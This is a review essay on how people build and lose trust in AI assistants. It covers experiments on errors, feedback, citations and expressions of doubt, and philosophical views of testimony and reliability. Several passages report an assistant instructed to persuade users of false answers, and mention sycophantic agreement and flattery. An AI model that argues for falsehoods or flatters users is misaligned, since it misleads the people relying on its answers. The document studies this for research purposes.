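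Average trust was nearly the same after an early error (3.11) as after a late one (3.01), but severity made a difference. After a late error, trust was 2.72 if the error was severe and 3.35 if it was mild. Differences between individual groups were significant only in the military scenario. Some participants forgave an early mistake entirely. One moderator who saw the AI get the first image wrong later called it a "surprisingly really good AI tool".

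These results weakly favor error-driven learning. The significant differences that Freel and colleagues list do not include the most direct comparison, between a severe first error and a severe last one in the military scenario. When they left out the groups that saw no errors, the combined effect of severity and timing was no longer significant (p = 0.08). They also asked about trust only once, shortly after the final image, when a late error was still fresh, so a rating the next day might have been different.

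Both formulas score every wrong answer as 0, however serious the mistake. The participants, however, took severity into account. One wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." This may be rational, since a source that makes rare but disastrous mistakes could deserve less trust than one that makes several trivial ones.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some participants watch a statistical algorithm make forecasts before they chose whether to rely on it or on a human forecaster. Those who had watched it were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attributed this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

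Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This held for estimates about a picture and for forecasts of which songs would be popular and who would be attracted to whom. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Logg and colleagues also found that professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which hurt their accuracy.

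The two findings conflict much less than their names suggest. In a footnote, Logg and colleagues pointed out that the 2015 paper concerns what happens after people see an algorithm err, although others had cited it as showing how often people use algorithms in general. People can favor an algorithm at first and still turn against it after seeing it fail. The experiments also used different measures. Some had people choose between forecasters, while others measured how far people moved their estimates toward advice.

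### Is trust built slowly and lost quickly?

The aversion result is one source of the common claim that trust is slow to build and quick to lose. Some of the support for this claim is weaker than it looks, because a user who updated her trust by Bayes' rule would show the same pattern. If she expects 90% accuracy, an error should lower her trust about nine times as much as a right answer raises it. To show that people overreact to errors, a study has to find a larger fall than that.

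In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally surprising, and found that participants changed their estimates slightly more often after the wrong ones. They caution that participants whose estimates were already near 100% had little room to raise them.

The strongest support comes from a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023). Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, along with its confidence in each. They bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was right, then found out. The researchers based the questions on fictional premises so that nobody could look up the answers. In the control group, the AI was right about 70% of the time and tended to be more confident when it was right. Another group saw ten answers like these, then five high-confidence wrong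 answers, then 45 more like the first ten.

The group that saw the confident errors bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group. Both models of updating would predict a good deal of recovery over 45 further questions, but bets hardly recovered, averaging 5.4 cents up to the 40th question and 5.3 cents after it. When the confident errors were all about maths or all about trivia, participants also lowered their bets on the other subject, by a little over half as much. Right answers given with low confidence did less harm to trust than confident errors.

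Yet a single confident error had no statistically detectable effect on bets, and nine errors lowered them no more than five did. The bets also measured something narrower than trust in the AI, because participants could bet heavily that an answer was wrong. A low bet therefore showed that they doubted their own ability to tell whether the answer was right, probably because the AI's confidence had misled them.

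Other findings suggest that trust can survive an obvious mistake. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants revised their beliefs less often just after the AI had made what they probably saw as an obvious mistake (10.7% of cases) than in other cases (22.0%). This gap may not reflect lost trust, because people who seldom revised their beliefs also met more of these apparent mistakes. After adjusting for differences between participants and questions, the gap fell to 0.7 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. Freel and colleagues also cite an older study in which participants kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure.

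Many users trust AI from the start rather than coming to trust it slowly, and feedback has to bring that trust down to the right level. Before participants in the dots experiment had seen the AI get anything right, they gave it a 65% chance of being right when it reported 50% confidence. Those who saw the standard version then became slightly less trusting, as they should have. The lay people in the appreciation experiments also gave extra weight to advice simply because they thought it came from an algorithm.

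Outside the laboratory, distrust may last longer than these experiments suggest, because someone who stops asking an assistant won't see the answers it later gets right. Misplaced trust may last longer too, because a user who never hears about an error has no reason to lower her trust, whatever her learning rate. Participants in the betting game and the dots experiment, by contrast, learned after every question whether the AI had been right.

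## What users rely on when no one tells them who was right

People who ask an assistant for advice that is hard to check, such as a diagnosis, seldom find out whether it was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Cameron Jones and colleagues, compares people who received the correct answers with people who didn't. Other studies look at what users rely on instead, such as citations and expressions of doubt.

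### Five conversations with the same assistant

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and gave their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. They got about half the questions right, no better than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and gave a new answer after each conversation.

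In the first three experiments, the assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Jones and colleagues told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. Each participant's first four conversations covered questions they had felt very sure about. The assistant argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The share of people who then switched to its answer shows how much its record had affected their reliance on it.

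In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one they had felt least sure about, with an average confidence of 21%. On that question, the assistant persuaded 95% of students after a perfect record, 80% after a mixed one and 61% after four wrong answers in a row. About 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were, so even the last group still followed the assistant to some extent. Yet these students rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, and they could have done very well by choosing whichever answer it argued against. In the dots experiment, too, people whose AI gave reversed confidence scores learned at best to ignore them.

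Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. The assistant's record now made no detectable difference. It persuaded 90% of the students after a perfect record, 88% after a mixed one and 89% after four wrong answers.

The two experiments took place at different times, so Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The last conversation was also a much harder test for the assistant, because the fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

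| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the consistently wrong assistant was slightly more persuasive than the consistently right one, though the difference could be due to chance. With feedback, students became much better at resisting the bad assistant and apparently worse at resisting the good one on the occasion when it was wrong. The second effect may have been reasonable. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and the feedback had just shown these students that two of their own confident answers were wrong. They may therefore have trusted an assistant that had been right four times out of four more than their own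 certainty.

Comparing hints with conversations helps separate the effect of the assistant's record from that of its arguments. Conversations persuaded 42% of students overall and hints only 17%, but when students received feedback, a good record made both more persuasive. Jones and colleagues take this to mean that people can learn to treat the assistant's answer as a useful signal, and that its arguments then persuade them further. They found no clear evidence that the record had a larger effect in conversations than with hints, although one secondary measure, the change in students' confidence, suggested that it did.

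### AI advisers and human advisers

Experiment 4 used American adults recruited online instead of students, and all of them received feedback. Some talked to GPT-5, and others talked to another participant whom the researchers had assigned an answer to defend. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. The human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

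The researchers hadn't told participants whether their adviser was an AI or a person. Most people who had talked to the AI recognized it, while those who had talked to a person were about as likely to guess "AI" as "human". Their guess made no detectable difference to whether they switched, so these results don't show that people give machines more credit than humans for being right.

The quality of the explanations seems a more likely reason. The human advisers were defending answers on subjects they often didn't understand. Even when their assigned answer was correct, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One told a partner that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". A participant who saw that the adviser's answer was correct might reasonably have attributed it to luck. The AI's messages were also about four times as long, and longer explanations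 tend to make people more confident. The experiment compared GPT-5 with uninformed amateurs, and a pharmacist or a solicitor might have done much better.

The experiment also tested whether trust in an AI grows with its record. In the first conversation, before it had any record, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. After four right answers it persuaded 90%, but the rise was not significant. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. That may be a little too strong, because the AI was arguing for a true answer in about 80% of those first conversations but in only half of the last ones. When the researchers compared conversations in which true and false answers were equally likely, its success rose from 74% to 90%. They hadn't originally planned that comparison, and the evidence for a rise was weaker when they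 used all the first conversations and adjusted for whether the AI's answer was true.

The percentages from all four experiments are hard to generalize to ordinary use. The first three sampled students at one American university, and nobody earned anything for accuracy. Five short conversations in one sitting give people few chances to catch an assistant contradicting itself. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5. Most importantly, the researchers instructed the assistant to persuade, whereas an ordinary assistant may back down when a user objects. The comparisons between people with and without feedback are more reliable, because both groups talked to the same persuasive assistant.

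### When a true answer is easier to defend

Even without feedback, users would have some protection if false answers were harder to argue for than true ones. That seemed to be the case in the first conversations of Experiments 1 and 2, where the assistant persuaded 84% of the people who disagreed with it when its answer was true and 57% when it was false. By the last conversation, true answers no longer had this advantage. In Experiment 1, false answers persuaded slightly more of these people than true ones did (82% against 76%), though that difference could be due to chance.

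Participants' confidence seems to explain this. The early questions were the ones they had felt surest about, and the last was among those they had felt least sure about. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations from the four experiments and estimated that being right raised the assistant's success by only about one percentage point when a participant was 50% confident, but by 17 points when a participant was 90% confident.

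Nearly all of that advantage came from participants who were initially right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the assistant's estimated chance of talking them out of the correct answer fell from 82% to 60%. For participants who were initially wrong, the same rise in confidence lowered its chance of correcting them only from 83% to 77%. Presumably many people who were sure and right knew something they could check the argument against. Someone who is guessing has no such knowledge, and people mostly consult assistants about things they are unsure of.

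This account rests on exploratory analyses, and the evidence is uneven. Experiment 3 showed no clear advantage for true answers in the first conversations without feedback (65% versus 59%). It also showed none for one-line hints, which suggests that the advantage depends on discussion. Some of the advantage arose because the AI abandoned its assigned position in 8% of the conversations in which that position was false, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it was true. Without these cases, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, although the link with confidence remained.

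A bigger problem with applying the result to real mistakes is that the true answer in these experiments was also the one the model would normally have given. Models may argue better for answers they would give anyway. If so, users might have no advantage when an assistant makes a real mistake, because the answer it would normally give is then the false one.

Even when participants resisted an assistant's false claims, they didn't trust its later answers any less. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, participants sided with the consistently wrong assistant in only 53% of disagreements, compared with 83% for the consistently right one. They also estimated afterwards that it had made more errors. Yet in the fifth conversation, they sided with it just as often as with the other assistant. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant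 was unreliable.

People who said they enjoyed thinking hard about problems were harder to sway, but people who claimed expertise in the subject were not. Flattery was the only feature of the assistant's opening message that predicted success in persuading people, though this correlation doesn't show that flattery changed anyone's mind.

### Judging an adviser by agreement

Earlier research on human advice was more encouraging. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) in which participants guessed the dates of historical events and then saw an adviser's estimate with a range around it. Participants adjusted to the quality of the advice without learning the correct dates. They may have noticed that a range as wide as 1100 to 2020 shows the adviser doesn't know, or that 1450 is far too early for the US constitution. An estimate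 of 1778 would reassure someone who half remembered 1787. Two-option questions reveal less about an adviser, because the answer can't be wildly wrong and a fluent argument can make even a bad answer look reasonable.

Jones and colleagues also cite Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), who found that people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. This can be a sensible way to judge an adviser, provided that one's own answers are usually right. Suppose a user is right with probability *u* and an adviser with probability *a* on two-option questions, and their errors are independent. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

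chance of agreement = u × a + (1 − u) × (1 − a)

A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate adviser on 66% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. Over many questions, she could tell which adviser is better without being told the correct answers. If she is right half the time, she will agree with each adviser on 50% of questions and can't tell which is better. If she does worse than chance, she will agree more often with the worse adviser.

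Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this signal. Each participant got exactly two of the first four questions right, and the assistant agreed with them on exactly two, whatever its accuracy. The experiments show that people struggle to judge an assistant when its agreement is no guide to its accuracy. They don't rule out people learning to judge one on topics they know better. The woman with the 52 answers may know her father's daily habits well enough for the assistant's agreement to be some evidence that it is right, while on drug interactions she is probably closer to guessing. Agreement is also weak evidence if the assistant is sycophantic, because it will tend to agree with her whether or not she is right.

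### Citations

Citations would be a good substitute for feedback if people followed them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, AAAI 2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, with links taken either from a web search on the answer or at random from earlier participants' questions.

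Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations earned more trust than random ones. Five citations earned no more trust than one. Participants could see a link's address by hovering over its number, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. For most of these answers, the citations apparently reassured them even though they didn't know where the links led.

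Ding and colleagues compared answers with no, one and five citations, but they treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person had given ten, so the results probably look more certain than they are. They also found that people trusted answers less when they had checked the citations. Checking may have exposed bad links, or people may have checked because they already doubted the answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations because participants chose when to check.

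### Words of doubt

An assistant can also warn users that it may be wrong. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had given in July 2023, half of which were wrong. For some participants, the researchers began a random half of the answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", and for others they used an impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but".

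The first-person wording lowered agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised participants' accuracy from 64% to 73%. The impersonal wording had smaller effects, which could have been due to chance. But people who never saw the AI's answers did as well as any group, at 74%. An estimated 93% of them chose to search the web, compared with 19% of those who saw answers without any expression of doubt, so the AI's answers had apparently replaced a better source.

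The researchers added the doubtful phrases at random, so the phrases did not indicate which answers were wrong, but they helped because so many answers were wrong. When the AI was wrong, a first-person phrase raised the share of participants who answered correctly from 44% to 52%. When the AI was right, it lowered that share from 92% to 89%. At those rates, random doubt would do more harm than good once an AI was right more than about 74% of the time. This threshold is rough because the estimates come from an exploratory analysis, but today's assistants are well above it on many kinds of question. On those questions, expressions of doubt are useful only if they appear more often with wrong answers. The first-person phrases also have a commercial drawback, since participants who saw them were less keen to use the system.

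### Corrections that readers miss

Sometimes the user is wrong and the assistant's reply corrects them. *Pushback in a Haystack* tests whether readers notice the correction. In its example prompts, a student or professor states something false and asks for reading on it. A student might write that sunspots increase every hundred years, when they actually do so about every eleven, and ask for search terms.

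Across seven models and five languages, *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that 65% of replies to such requests challenged the false statement in some way. Usually fewer than half of those said outright that it was wrong. The rest used softer phrases, such as "an oversimplification". Replies averaged 47 lines, and the challenge took up only two or three.

In the second part of the study, 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rated how accurate such statements were before and after reading a model's reply. For English and German speakers, only an explicit correction reliably lowered belief in the false statement. After an indirect correction, they rated the statement as inaccurate only about 29% of the time. Even after an explicit one, English speakers did so 47% of the time and German speakers 44%.

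Participants believed they were there to judge the quality of the suggested search terms, so many were probably not checking for errors. That makes the task more realistic, since a student looking for something to read isn't checking for errors either. Unlike the other participants, Chinese speakers showed a significant fall in belief only when the reply first affirmed the statement and then corrected it indirectly. With three languages and four kinds of reply, each group had only about 25 people, so this difference may be due to chance. The Chinese speakers were also better educated than the others, which makes it hard to attribute the difference to language.

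A user who misses the correction may think the assistant confirmed her mistake. If she later learns the truth, she may blame the assistant for an error it had tried to correct.

### What users say about checking

Outside experiments, users decide for themselves which answers to check. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. Of the 187 who used such models, 68% said they had come across one and 14% weren't sure. Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% said not at all, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one.

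Some of that loss happened during the survey itself, which included an example of a hallucination. After seeing it, one participant wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". She still didn't know which of those answers were wrong, but the example had apparently made her doubt them when months of use had not.

About 38% said they always checked the model's answers, 51% said they sometimes did and 11% said they never did. The first figure is probably too high, because Ryser and colleagues found people who claimed to check everything but also relied uncritically on AI summaries. A quarter of participants said they decided whether to check based on what was at stake, which makes sense. Others checked when an answer seemed strange. That will catch clumsy errors, but hallucinations are by definition plausible, so the answers that most need checking may arouse no suspicion.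 Ryser and colleagues describe their participants' trust as calibrated to the situation. Their survey shows that people adjust their trust, but not whether they do so correctly, because nobody recorded how often the answers were right.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) compared users' beliefs with their accuracy in three small surveys over six months at a German university campus. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, some of whom joined or left between surveys. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%, and the average rating of its reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 out of 8. Between the first and last surveys, the share who thought AI got every simple problem right rose from 22% to 48%.

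Participants also worked on four maths problems, with ChatGPT if they wanted. The hardest asked them to maximize profit under several constraints. In the last survey, 94% said ChatGPT's solution to it was correct, but only 48% of the answers were. The size of this gap is uncertain because only people who had used ChatGPT rated its solution, so the two percentages may describe different groups. The paper's abstract also gives a smaller gap of about 35 points for the most complex problems. Without a control group or significance tests, the surveys can't show that using AI caused any of these changes.

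In the last survey, 70% of participants said they used AI to check whether something was correct, up from 52% in the first. These checks may catch mistakes in their own work, but they give participants no feedback on whether ChatGPT's answers are correct.

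## When a record of correct answers justifies trusting the next one

A user who learns whether some of an assistant's answers were right must still judge how far that record supports trusting the next one. Philosophers have long debated the same problem with human speakers, and they disagree about whether a hearer needs any record to be justified in trusting a speaker.

### Evidence first or belief by default

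The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces the two main positions on testimony to the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Thomas Reid. On Hume's view, a hearer may believe a speaker only if she has positive reasons to think him reliable, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on other people's word. On Reid's view, she may believe him unless she has reason to doubt what he says.

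Hume's requirement is hard to meet for testimony in general. Someone who checks Alice's reports by asking Bill has to check Bill too, and nobody has time to confirm much history or medicine for herself. Testimony also varies in quality, since people report their own taste in music more accurately than they report on politics. Some of Hume's followers therefore ask only for evidence about the particular speaker on the particular kind of subject. This narrower requirement works for a friend who says he has a puppy, because one can visit and see it. It works badly for a stranger who gives a traveller directions to a hotel, because following them seems reasonable even though the traveller knows almost nothing about him.

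Reid thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that they have some sense of when not to. His critics reply that this permits gullibility. In one of their examples, aliens drop a notebook that seems to be written in English and to report that tigers have eaten some of their friends. A reader has no particular reason to doubt the report, but believing it would be odd.

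On Hume's view, the woman with the 52 answers needs evidence of how her assistant does on the kind of question she is asking, but she knows how only four answers turned out, and those are spread over several subjects. Whether Reid's view lets her trust the assistant depends on where the right to believe comes from. If it comes from the natural honesty of people, it doesn't obviously extend to a language model. But the philosopher Tyler Burge, whom Goldman quotes, says a person may accept anything intelligible that is presented to her as true unless she has stronger reasons not to, which would include what a chatbot tells her.

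Even then, the right to believe is easy to lose. Goldman imagines someone resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while a voice nearby describes the passing traffic. He may believe the voice until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A user who finds that her assistant described a lease without opening the file is in a similar position. Most AI users in the survey by Ryser and colleagues had already encountered a hallucination, and that experience is arguably reason enough to want evidence. The choice between Hume and Reid therefore matters most for newcomers, who have no record of past answers to judge by and haven't yet had a bad experience.

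### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman considered a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree on a question she can't judge herself. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the two experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two by people qualified to judge them, signs of interest or bias, and track records. An AI user can get some of each, but much of it is weak.

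Arguments are the easiest evidence to get, because an assistant will generate them for its answer at any length. A novice usually can't check the premises. Goldman thought she might still notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, and a user could look for the same thing by having two assistants argue. But he warned that quick, smooth replies may reflect polish and not knowledge, and almost every assistant replies that way. In the study by Jones and colleagues, the assistant persuaded unsure participants of false answers nearly as often as of true ones.

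A second assistant's agreement is easy to get, but it adds evidence only if that assistant is less likely to agree when the first is wrong than when it is right. This is doubtful if both learned from much the same text.

Appraisals of human experts include degrees, licences and ratings. The nearest equivalent for AI is a published test score, although the test questions may be unlike the user's own. As for bias, Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A user can easily find out which company sells her assistant, but this doesn't help her much in choosing between two commercial assistants, because both companies want to keep her as a customer.

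Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence, but a novice who can't judge the experts' answers needs some way to tell which of their past answers were right. His solution is that some answers become easy to check later. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. A novice can also watch a repair and see whether the machine works again. Goldman specified that it should recover faster than untreated machines do. The woman lacked this comparison when her father's rash faded.

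A right answer is also stronger evidence of reliability if it was hard to guess. Someone who names the one medicine in thousands that cures a patient gives us more reason to trust their next answer than someone who gets a yes-or-no question right. A person who only guessed would still get three yes-or-no questions in a row right one time in eight.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a user has checked *n* answers and found no errors. If the assistant's true error rate is *p* and its errors are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

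(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 checks with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%. An assistant with a higher error rate would produce such a record less than one time in twenty.

| Checks without an error | Exact 95% upper bound on the error rate | Approximation (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
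| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Someone who asks one question a week and checks every answer would need almost six years to reach 300.

The bound is higher than the best estimate of the error rate. A Bayesian estimate with a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every error rate as equally likely, gives an expected error rate of 1/302, or 0.3%, after 300 right answers. The bound is more useful when a mistake could do serious harm, because it shows how often the assistant could be wrong and still have produced this record.

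Hume wrote that a hundred uniform cases with a single exception give "a pretty strong degree of assurance". One error in 100 checks is still consistent with an error rate of almost 5%. With 300 checks, the upper bound on the error rate is 1% if there are no errors and about 1.6% if there is one. The woman with the 52 answers knows whether four of them were right, and one of those was wrong. Even if the four were a random sample, she couldn't rule out an error rate of 75%.

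These figures assume that the checks are perfect. If a user's checks catch only half of the errors, the bound doubles, and 300 answers with no detected errors are consistent with an error rate of up to 2%. The checks must also be independent. Asking one question in 50 wordings doesn't give her 50 checks of the assistant's general accuracy, because a single gap in its knowledge could make all 50 answers wrong.

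### When the record doesn't carry over

The bound applies only to questions like the ones the user checked. Suppose she gets 3,000 answers over several years and checks the 300 that she can look up quickly, all of which are right. If the assistant is wrong on 10% of the other 2,700, she has received 270 wrong answers without finding one. This could realistically happen, because facts that are easy to look up probably also appeared often in the text the model learned from.

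She could avoid the problem by choosing 300 answers at random and checking every one, however much trouble it took. At the same error rates, she would find about 27 errors. Some people instead check the answers that look strange, which may make the assistant look worse than it is.

A change of topic causes a similar problem. If the 300 checks were all about leases, they give no upper bound on the error rate for drug doses. If she spread them evenly over ten topics, she has 30 for each, and the upper bound on the error rate for any one topic is about 10%. She can pool the checks only if she has reason to think the assistant is about equally good at all ten topics.

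A user might reasonably assume that a human expert who understands one drug interaction can handle a similar one. The same assumption is riskier with a machine. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, point out that a small error in a computer's input may cause a large error in its output. The paper predates ChatGPT, and current assistants cope with misspellings much better than older programs did. Still, when two questions look alike to a user, the model may be less reliable on one than on the other.

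Her record can also stop applying when her questions stay the same, because the developer may replace the model but keep its name. Suppose this happened after the 200th of her 300 clean checks. Only the last 100 apply to the new model, so the upper bound on its error rate is 3%, but she will still think it is 1% if she doesn't know about the replacement.

A developer's past success is some reason to expect its new model to be good, just as Goldman allowed novices to infer that people trained by a proven expert probably have similar expertise. But a new model can be better on average and still get questions wrong that its predecessor got right. Checks of the old model can therefore justify starting with a favourable opinion of the new one, but the new model still needs its own checks.

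### Pritchard's argument and the parachute

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that high accuracy wouldn't justify trust even if the model stayed the same. He accepts that generative AI is generally reliable, meaning that its answers are very likely to be accurate. He begins by distinguishing trust in a person from trust in an object.

Both kinds of trust involve reliance, but trusting a person takes more. Pritchard argues that a person must at least believe what she says to deserve trust as a source of information. He borrows the example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because her job requires it. Her pupils can and should rely on her lessons, but he thinks they would feel betrayed if they found out what she believed. In his view, generative AI can't meet this condition because it imitates human reasoning without understanding its output, and so has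 no beliefs about it.

This part of the argument matters little to a user who only wants to know whether an answer is right, since the creationist teacher's pupils learned accurate biology regardless of what she believed.

In the second part, Pritchard argues that an object deserves trust only if the outcome we rely on it for could not easily fail to occur. Philosophers call this *safety*. A man dangling from a penthouse balcony isn't safe even if he keeps his grip, because he could easily have lost it. Pritchard then imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it come close to failing on every jump. He says the parachute is reliable but that nobody should trust it.

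He holds that knowledge requires safety as well. Someone who concludes from the long odds that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but in his view she doesn't know it, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. She would know it if she had read the result in a respected newspaper, which takes care to print the right numbers.

Pritchard argues last that AI answers are unsafe, meaning that an AI could easily give false answers even though it usually gives true ones by imitating experts. He points to hallucinations, and to the way an AI usually withdraws a false claim as soon as the user challenges it. He takes this as a sign that the AI was indifferent to the truth rather than confused or lying. He concludes that no one can gain knowledge by relying on AI alone, but that a user can gain it with AI's help if she checks the answers independently.

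The parachute case is less decisive than it looks. Most skydivers would refuse a parachute that failed once in 100 jumps, because the risk of death is far too high. Pritchard says that jumpers carry a reserve so that they could not easily be left without a parachute, and not because the main one has a low success rate. But a reserve also improves the odds. If each parachute fails once in 100 jumps and the failures are independent, both will fail only once in 10,000 jumps.

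To separate safety from probability, suppose two parachutes fail equally often. One nearly jams on every jump, while the other opens easily unless the packer has made a rare mistake. If a skydiver can't inspect either one and will jump under the conditions they were tested in, she has no obvious reason to prefer the second.

She does have a reason if the conditions may change. A little damp might make the first parachute fail on half its jumps and leave the second unaffected. Safety, on this reading, concerns what would happen if things were slightly different, and a record from the old conditions can't show that. So Pritchard's worry deserves attention even from people who reject his account of knowledge. A user can partly test whether an answer is fragile by asking the same question in several wordings and seeing whether the answer changes, though a consistent answer may still be wrong.

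The lottery case separates safety from probability more clearly, since a ticket may be less likely to win than the printed result is to contain a misprint. But the case is about when we should say that someone knows something. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer mainly needs to know how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

Pritchard's claim that AI could easily be wrong also seems too general. He doesn't measure how often a small change to a question produces a false answer, and this presumably happens less with questions about the capital of France than with questions about an obscure court case. One of his main examples, that tiny changes to an image can ruin an AI's description of it, relies on research from 2019. The newspaper in his lottery example counts as safe because its staff check the results, so an assistant that checked its answers as carefully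 might count as safe too. He accepts that developers may eventually solve the problem.

### Reading an instrument

Pritchard denies that generative AI has beliefs and compares it to a thermometer. Other philosophers have asked whether people could gain knowledge from AI as they do from a thermometer. Ernest Sosa, whose view Freiman and Miller discuss, thinks instruments and human testimony work in fundamentally the same way, because both regularly indicate the truth. Freiman and Miller object that an instrument is reliable only because people calibrate and maintain it. Even standard time is a weighted average of several atomic clocks, which technicians recalibrate when they drift too far apart.

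If an AI's answer is like a thermometer reading, the user needs a record of correct answers or similar grounds for trusting it. Freiman and Miller quote Sanford Goldberg's remark that relying on a thermometer is only as good as the user's own grounds for it, such as its observed track record or reasons to trust the manufacturer.

Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, argues that the record has to show that the instrument is stable, not that it is accurate. An owner who knows that a clock is always ten minutes fast can still use it to tell the time, but a clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast is useless. Iizuka found that ChatGPT tended to mistranslate certain philosophical terms into Japanese in recurring ways, so a translator who knew the pattern could correct the errors.

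This is a good description of how experienced users work, but working this way is hard. In the dots experiment, many participants never learned to exploit an AI's reversed confidence. The new model may also have different quirks from the old one, so a translator who keeps making the old corrections could introduce errors.

Iizuka also shows how a user can form mostly true beliefs from a poor source if she is good at filtering its answers. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, and the user correctly recognises true answers as true and false ones as false with probability *b*. Then the share of the answers she believes that are true is:

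ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If the AI is right 60% of the time and the user's filter is right 90% of the time, she will accept 54 of every 60 true answers and 4 of every 40 false ones, so about 93% of what she believes will be true. Iizuka presents this as a simple model and says it is unknown whether people filter AI answers that well. Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination scores of about 0.6, which suggests that people don't. If the user's filter were right 60% of the time, only 69% of the beliefs she got from the same AI would be true.

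### Machine testimony

Freiman and Miller think some machine outputs are closer to testimony than to instrument readings. An airport employee who announces a gate change asserts something, and they see no good reason to deny that a computer making the same announcement over the same loudspeaker does something similar. They call this *quasi-testimony*. For an output to count, the designers must have built the machine to produce something sufficiently like human testimony, and the output must meet a standard like the one that would apply to a human speaker in the same setting.

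Users can then trust the output partly because they recognise the standard. Passengers expect airport announcements to be right, and the airport knows this. It is less clear what standard a general-purpose assistant follows when it writes a poem in one reply and explains a drug dose in the next. Designers can also break the standard on purpose. Freiman and Miller mention telephone queues where the recorded voice may give callers a false position to stop them hanging up.

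*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) updated the idea for systems like ChatGPT. An output counts as *AI-testimony* if it states or implies a proposition, an AI generated it without another person's direct involvement, and the user experiences it much as she would a person's statement. Freiman's definition of gaining knowledge this way adds only that the proposition must be true, so read literally, it would count a lucky guess as knowledge. The account classifies what a chatbot produces but gives users no way to decide which answers to believe.

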